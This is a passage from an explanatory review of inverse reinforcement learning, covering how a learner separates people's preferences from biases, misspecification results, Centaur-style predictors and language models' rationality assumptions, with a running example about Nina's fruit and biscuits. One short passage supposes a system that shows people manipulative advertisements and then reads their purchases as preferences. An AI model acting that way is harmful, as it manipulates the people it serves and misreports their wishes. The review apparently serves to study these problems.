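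Tasks with known rewards provide stronger evidence. If a colleague asks Nina for an orange and she brings one, she is not an anti-rational planner, at least in that task. Reddy and colleagues used such tasks to learn how people thought a spacecraft would move. The method assumes that Nina adopted the assigned goal and that she plans the same way when she pursues her own goals. The second assumption may fail if she is more careful when running errands for other people.

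The learner could also ask the demonstrator which of her choices were mistakes. Answering a question is behaviour, so her answers are already in Christiano's table, and they add nothing unless the learner assumes they are usually true. This is often sensible, but Mindermann and Armstrong list reasons for caution. When researchers argued with participants about the Allais paradox, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational. The order of questions can affect how people assess their own values, and people are partly blind to their own biases.

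Examining a decision-maker's internal reasoning might help separate preferences from mistakes when behaviour alone cannot. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting as though he holds that pair, and Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and the equivalent problem for a human brain is much harder.

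### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a learner can separate a demonstrator's preferences from its biases under a few weak assumptions. Their learner represents the demonstrator's planner as a neural network designed to imitate a standard planning algorithm, and fits the network to demonstrations. Both of their methods assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments.

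The first method also assumes known rewards for some tasks. It fits the planner to 7,000 of these tasks, then holds the planner fixed and infers the rewards in 1,000 others. The second method uses no known rewards but assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

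The demonstrators were simulated agents in small grid worlds. One was optimal, two discounted the future hyperbolically, one looked only a short way ahead, and two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner earned when it used the inferred rewards.

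| Learner's planner | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann agent | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network fitted using known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network fitted from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planning algorithm, no network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

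The second learning method roughly matched the better of the two fixed assumptions in each column, so its main advantage was that nobody had to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy. Known rewards improved results further with noisy demonstrators, especially those that discounted hyperbolically. When demonstrators were not noisy, an exact planning algorithm that ignored their biases did better than any network. Shah and colleagues conclude that the errors the network introduced outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

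One of their checks resembles the theoretical problem. When the second method skipped the training on an optimal agent, its score fell from 86.4 to 2.6 percent. It was 2.6 percent for every demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred rewards had almost nothing to do with the behaviour. Yet this version predicted actions better. For the optimal demonstrator, it correctly predicted 72.4 percent of moves in grids with the same rewards but new walls, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that had the training. A researcher choosing between them by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version that failed to recover useful rewards.

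### Large models that predict human choices

Researchers have since built better predictors of human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model that they trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on people it had not seen, Centaur gave their choices a geometric mean probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for specialised psychological models. It beat those models in all but one experiment and predicted behaviour in some new kinds of experiment.

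Centaur is trained to predict each choice, and its training data doesn't label any choices as mistakes. A perfect version would supply the policy π, which Mindermann and Armstrong assume the learner already has.

Critics have also questioned how Centaur makes its predictions. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat them. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the task instructions with an instruction to always output the letter J. Centaur then predicted people's choices less accurately, but still better than the specialised models on all four tasks tested.

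The evidence suggests that such models use more than past choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data. When information about what participants had seen and the feedback they had received was hidden, the models lost 75.7 percent of their gains from training and did worse than chance. Models with about a billion parameters or fewer matched the 70-billion-parameter one on new participants, but larger models remained clearly better on new experiments. Oh and Gobet recommend using these models to estimate how predictable behaviour is, and so how much a theory has left to explain, but do not regard the models as explanations of how people choose.

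Good prediction also does not guarantee realistic behaviour. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which one of two options gives a reward 80 percent of the time until the odds switch halfway through. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice is right on most trials, but it would never adapt to the switch if it played by itself. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like scores and exploration when Centaur played a different task by itself, but Namazova and colleagues found that its play in that task lacked the main effect seen in people.

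*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) collected choices from 591 people who each did several of twelve tasks, then trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. When predicting choices involving risk or delay from a different category of task, the model gave the actual choice an average probability of 49 percent, compared with 45 percent for a smaller retrained version of Centaur and 48 percent for an ordinary language model with no such training. The model picks up tendencies that people carry from one task to another, but a stable tendency can be a preference or a bias. Someone who gambles in every task may enjoy risk or may always overestimate their chances.

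Centaur can still help researchers build better behaviour models. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They used a language model to generate a hypothesis, which was that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Centaur predicted some choices that this rule failed to predict, in which people sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which fitted the data as well as Centaur did and was easy to interpret. To call any of those choices a mistake, they would also have had to assume that people wanted the better product.

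### Whether there is a reward to recover

All of this assumes that people have a reward function to find. Christiano suspects that cognitive science may eventually show that the question was not well defined. He suggests that the most principled answer to what the human brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by a person's values.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) raises the broader objection that preferences are an inadequate representation of human values. It argues that a utility function leaves out the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Suppose Nina cannot say whether a job in research or a job in medicine would be better for her, and a slightly higher salary in medicine would not settle the matter. If the two jobs had equal utility,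 the higher salary would make her prefer medicine. If one had more utility, she would prefer it. A Boltzmann learner would fit her hesitation by giving the jobs similar utilities and treating the rest as noise.

The learner can also change people's apparent preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the product. The advertisements may have given people a new taste or made them act against the tastes they already had, and the purchases would be the same in either case.

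One reply is that a reward function can be useful without describing anything in a person's mind. Bellot and colleagues describe a hibernating bear as acting as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people predict how bears will behave as the climate changes, whether or not bears hold such a belief. The route preferences inferred from Google Maps trips were likewise useful whether or not drivers have anything like them in mind.

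This reply is convincing for predicting behaviour, or when people can easily reject a bad recommendation, but it gives no way to choose between summaries that fit equally well. One colleague may conclude that Nina wants apples on busy days, and another that she wants oranges but is too rushed to reach for them. Both will correctly predict what she takes tomorrow, but if she is busy and asks them to fetch her fruit, one will bring apples and the other oranges.

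## What happens when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

On reflection, Nina would rather not eat the biscuits in the office kitchen, but the tin is open and she eats one on seven afternoons in ten. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule, which doesn't account for temptation, infers that she prefers eating biscuits, with a scaled preference of ln(7/3), or 0.85. If it does her shopping, it will keep buying them. As when she grabbed apples in a hurry, more data makes the learner more confident in a false conclusion. The 95 percent margin of error shrinks from about 1.4 after ten afternoons to 0.14 after a thousand.

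The learner's behaviour model is misspecified when it differs from the process that produced the behaviour. Every model of a person is misspecified to some degree, so it matters which errors are harmless and how much damage the others do.

### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) assume the learner has unlimited data, so it finds a reward function under which its model reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly. They work out when this reward function must agree with the true one. Their weaker standard of agreement requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

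| Learner's model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the likeliest | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

The optimality model does badly even when it is correct, because optimal behaviour shows which policy is best but not how the others compare.

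The Boltzmann model is more robust. Suppose Nina likes apples best, then oranges, then bananas, and she takes an apple 80 percent of the time and each of the other fruits 10 percent. Under the Boltzmann rule she would choose oranges more often than bananas, so the model is wrong about her. A Boltzmann learner still correctly infers that she likes apples best, but it also infers that she likes oranges and bananas equally. This error matters only when there are no apples. In the biscuit example, the learner gets her favorite wrong, because her most frequent action is not the one she prefers.

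Maximum causal entropy can give wrong results even when the demonstrator follows the ordinary Boltzmann rule. In the earlier example of a driver with one route to the left and two to the right, all equally good, the causal entropy model predicts a right turn two-thirds of the time. If the driver turns each way half the time, a learner using that model infers that the left route is better by ln 2. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that a wrong weight is the only error this model tolerates if the learner must recover the whole ranking.

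A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred rewards. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β seriously harms reward learning, but their learners had only a few pieces of feedback.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

Neither a wrong discount rate nor a wrong model of what actions do is harmless in this sense. Suppose Nina can walk straight to her desk, which is worth 1 to her, or go through the kitchen, which is worth nothing. A second reward function also subtracts 1,800 when she enters the kitchen and adds 2,000 when she leaves it one step later. If her discount factor is 0.9, the later 2,000 is worth exactly 1,800 when she enters, so the two amounts cancel and she behaves as before. We therefore couldn't tell the two reward functions apart from any record of her behaviour.

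If her discount factor is 0.91, the payment is worth 1,820, and the second reward function favours the kitchen by 20 to 1. A learner that assumes 0.9 treats the two reward functions as interchangeable, even though they have opposite implications for her. A smaller error in the discount factor would cause the same problem if the offsetting amounts were larger. Moving reward between time steps in this way is called potential shaping.

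A learner can also get the reward backwards if it does not know which dynamics the demonstrator had in mind. Suppose a robot that steps right on a slippery floor moves straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these movements. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the robot has the same reason to step right under either. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, stepping right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

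*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct answer, contrary to what Skalse and Abate assumed in their first paper. It measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the first paper asked only whether they agree exactly. To calculate the distance, Skalse and Abate remove everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, scale what remains to a standard size, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the opposite ranking. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

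By this measure, any error in the discount rate or the dynamics, however small, can leave the inferred reward function about as far from the truth as an unrelated one. This result holds for all three standard models and almost any other model that discounts exponentially. It matters because estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the reward. If Nina prefers apples by 0.01 and β is 1, she takes apples 50.25 percent of the time. If she prefers oranges by the same amount, she takes apples 49.75 percent of the time. The rankings are opposite, but a learner would need about 150,000 choices to tell either frequency reliably from an even split. A mistake here would hardly matter to Nina, but excluding tiny rewards does not solve the problem, because large rewards can cancel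 and leave only a slight preference between policies.

These are worst-case results, and one bad pair of reward functions is enough to prove them. A reward of −1,800 for entering a kitchen and 2,000 for leaving it is unlikely in practice. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the learner to plausible reward functions may remove the bad pairs, provided the true reward function remains. In the extreme case where only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount rate does not affect which policies are optimal, so an error in it may do no harm.

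### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they too begin with a worst case. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward function has one unknown parameter, θ. When θ is near 0 she likes low numbers, and when it is near 1 she likes high ones. She picks 1, so the learner infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but she greatly overvalues a tiny range of numbers around 1. Because the range is so narrow, given the true θ, the learner's model predicts her overall behaviour almost perfectly, yet the learner's estimate of θ is as wrong as it could be.

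Hong and colleagues prove that, if actions are continuous, one can construct such a case for any data set. The construction places the person's bias exactly at the actions that happen to be in the data. They doubt that this would occur in practice, because a second data set from the same person would probably contain none of those actions.

Their positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters vary, the logarithm of each action's probability must have a single peak and curve downwards from it at no less than some rate c. Roughly, once an action has started to become less likely as a reward rises, it cannot become more likely again. Then

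expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the divergence is between the person's true policy and the learner's model of it, in the states that the person visits. Cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the bound on the error itself.

The condition can fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move if a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not if it is in between. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues do not establish how often it holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. Doubling every reward changes the parameters without changing any rankings, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together even though they rank everything in reverse order.

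Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can cause, and both bounds are proportional to the size of the error. These bounds seem to contradict Skalse and Abate's result, but Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which excludes the offsetting rewards behind that result. The bounds are also very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound for dynamics is 75,000 times the error in the transition probabilities. An error of 0.01 gives a bound of 750 nats, which is so large that it rules out almost nothing.

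Their experiments are therefore more informative than the bounds. In three grid worlds, a simulated demonstrator could cross dangerous ground to reach a goal or settle for a nearer, smaller reward. Some demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip, and others discounted the future too steeply. The learner assumed neither bias and had to infer the value of the goal. Its error grew as its model diverged from the demonstrator's policy, but less than proportionally and without sudden jumps. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged the thrusters or had not finished training.

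Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten people, who often misjudged gravity and crashed, as Reddy and colleagues' players had, and trained a program to imitate them. They started the learner with a model of a near-optimal pilot and gradually mixed in the imitation model. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily as they did. However, they improved the learner's model by adding one trained on the people's own landings, which is easier than correcting a partly wrong theory.

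Which result matters in practice depends on how much freedom the learner has in choosing a reward. In all of these experiments, the unknown reward was a single number with an obvious meaning, such as a position. With so few possible rewards, a slightly wrong model is likely to give a slightly wrong reward, and Hong and colleagues' evidence is the better guide. A neural network that can assign any reward to any transition has room for offsetting rewards, so Skalse and Abate's warning applies in full, especially if someone then uses the learned reward under different dynamics. Neither result helps with Nina's biscuits, where the error in the model is already large.

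### Biases that reveal more than rationality

Chan and colleagues measured the damage from large modelling errors by simulating people with eight kinds of irrationality. Each kind changes one part of the equation that defines optimal values. For example, optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and myopic people ignore rewards more than a few steps ahead. The learner computed exact posteriors, so only the behaviour model could cause its mistakes.

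Using a Boltzmann model for a person who had a different bias did far more harm than any difference between the biases. In one case, a myopic person walks to a small reward because a larger one is too far ahead for her to consider. The Boltzmann model treats her choice as if she had considered both, so the learner infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

When the learner had the right model, seven of the eight biases could, at some strength, make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. One reason a bias can help is that a perfectly rational Nina always takes the apple, however much she prefers it, while a noisy Nina makes fewer mistakes the more she prefers it. The learner can therefore infer the strength of her preference from how often she errs.

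Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of a car merging into traffic, with four candidate reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. Those who planned three or five steps ahead merged normally under some, but left the road to overtake under those that rewarded speed enough.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of a separate reward estimate to the truth (maximum 1) |
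|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

Guessing among four candidates would also give 25 percent, so the behaviour of the most far-sighted drivers revealed almost nothing about which candidate was correct. The practical effect was smaller than these figures suggest. Cars that optimised the separate estimates achieved normalised returns of 0.94, 0.98 and 0.86 respectively.

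A learner can benefit from modelling a bias even if its model is imperfect. In many of the simulations, knowing the type of bias but not its strength still gave much better inferences than the Boltzmann model. So did assuming the wrong kind of myopia, such as a steep discount rate for someone who had a short horizon. In the biscuit example, a learner that allowed for temptation at all might therefore do much better than one that ignored it. But each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have several at once, and a researcher cannot check the reward inferred from a real person's behaviour against a known one.

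### Errors that persist

Often the type of bias isn't known either. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) proposes a remedy that assumes only that people are consistent. In the paper's example, a person can walk to work by three routes, of which B is the best, but she takes route A four days in a row. If the learner knows her reward function, the Boltzmann rule still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent of the others.

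Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, but each person has one policy and keeps to it. The learner starts from this distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts.

An example with two routes, A and B, shows the effect. Suppose the person has one of two policies, one that takes A nine times in ten and one that takes B nine times in ten, and that B's advantage over A, multiplied by β, is 2. The formula gives the policy that favours B a prior probability of 83 percent. After she takes A four days in a row, the learner is almost certain that she has the policy that favours A, and it gives a 90 percent probability that she will take A on the fifth day. The ordinary Boltzmann rule gives A a 12 percent probability, however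 often she has taken it.

The difference matters even more when the reward is unknown. Suppose the learner is comparing two hypotheses, that route A is better by this amount and that route B is better by the same amount. Under the ordinary rule, four days on route A favour the first hypothesis by about 3,000 to 1, and every further day multiplies the odds by about seven. Under the policy distribution, the same four days favour it by only 5 to 1, and further days add almost nothing, because the learner counts a habit as one piece of evidence rather than many. The learner may still favour the wrong hypothesis, but it does not become certain of it.

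Real tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network that takes the current state and a random vector, with each vector producing a different policy. The training rewards policies that score well and differ from one another. As a person acts, the learner infers which vectors fit her behaviour.

They tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The method predicted people's actions far better than the Boltzmann rule and about as well as behaviour cloning, which needed much more human data. The method adapted within a single game of less than three minutes. An AI partner that used it also cooperated better with a simulated human than an AI partner that used the Boltzmann rule.

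In these tests the learner knew the reward function and only had to predict behaviour. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that the model will also improve reward inference, but did not test this. The model still assumes that good policies are more common than bad ones, so it alone would not reveal that Nina wants to avoid the biscuits.

### Demonstrators who teach

Some departures from efficient behaviour are deliberate. Someone who shows a new colleague how to prepare chicken may wash her hands with exaggerated care. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model such a demonstrator as choosing a trajectory j according to what an observer would infer from it:

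P(j | reward) ∝ P(observer infers the reward | j)^α

The observer in this formula assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, and α measures how hard the demonstrator tries to be clear. Suppose two equally good paths lead to the same goal. An observer would give the true goal a probability of 62.5 percent after seeing the first path and 83.3 percent after seeing the second. A person who is only doing the task takes each path half the time, while a teacher with an α of 10 takes the second 95 percent of the time.

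In one experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. They knew which colours were safe and which lost them points. Half earned only their own points, and the other half, the teachers, also earned whatever another person would win after watching them. The first group took efficient routes. The teachers went out of their way to step on safe colours and often paced back and forth over them, returning to earlier squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group.

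A standard IRL program, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task, recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers than from people who were actually doing so. The misspecified model helped here because the demonstrators were compensating for it. But Ho and colleagues prevented the program from assigning a positive reward to any coloured tile. Without that restriction, it might have inferred from people pacing over the orange tiles that those tiles had a positive reward.

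A learner could instead assume that it is being taught, but then it may see lessons the demonstrator never intended. If Nina walks straight to the goal because she is in a hurry, such a learner may infer that the tiles she missed are dangerous, since a teacher would have stepped on the safe ones. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the two assumptions when the learner does not know whether the person is teaching. It proves that the literal interpretation is more robust to being wrong in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff, and its experiments with human data support this. So although people do teach, a learner that is unsure should take their behaviour at face value.

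### Demonstrators who are still learning

A demonstrator may also be finding out what she likes while the learner watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what the learner can infer about her preferences under two assumptions about how she improves.

The weaker assumption is that she has "no regret" in the long run, meaning that her average shortfall from the best fixed action shrinks to zero. The learner can then nearly match her by treating her latest action as the best one, since its total loss will be at most 1 more than hers. But the learner cannot in general infer anything else. If Nina takes an apple every day from the start, she has no regret whether she likes only apples or likes every fruit equally.

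The stronger assumption is that she follows the Boltzmann rule using reward estimates that approach the true values. The learner can then treat the frequencies of all her actions so far as Boltzmann probabilities and infer the rewards from them. Suppose Nina chooses evenly between two fruits for ten days and then takes apples 88 percent of the time, which corresponds to a scaled preference of 2. On average, her record would give an estimate of 0.80 after 20 days, 1.68 after 100 and 1.96 after 1,000, because her early experiments bias the estimate less as the record grows.

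The proof gives a weaker guarantee when the demonstrator rarely takes some actions, because the error bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action. It also makes the strong assumption that the demonstrator's estimates eventually settle on the true values. A habit or a false belief can prevent this. For example, someone could keep learning about biscuits for years without getting any better at resisting them.

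### What language models assume about people

Language models are increasingly used to interpret what people want, and their interpretations depend on assumptions about behaviour. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict or simulate people's choices, and compared the answers with a large data set of human decisions. The models' answers were closer to expected value theory, under which people choose the option with the highest average pay-off, than to people's actual choices.

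Those models are more than two years old, so the result may not hold for their successors. Further training can also change how well a model predicts people, as it did with Centaur.

Liu and colleagues also compared how language models and people interpret someone else's decisions, and found that the models' inferences were highly correlated with people's. People also tend to assume that others are rational. A developer who checked a model's interpretations against human judgements could therefore find close agreement even where both were wrong. Nina's colleagues, who see her at the biscuit tin most afternoons, may be as confident as the learner that she likes having it there.
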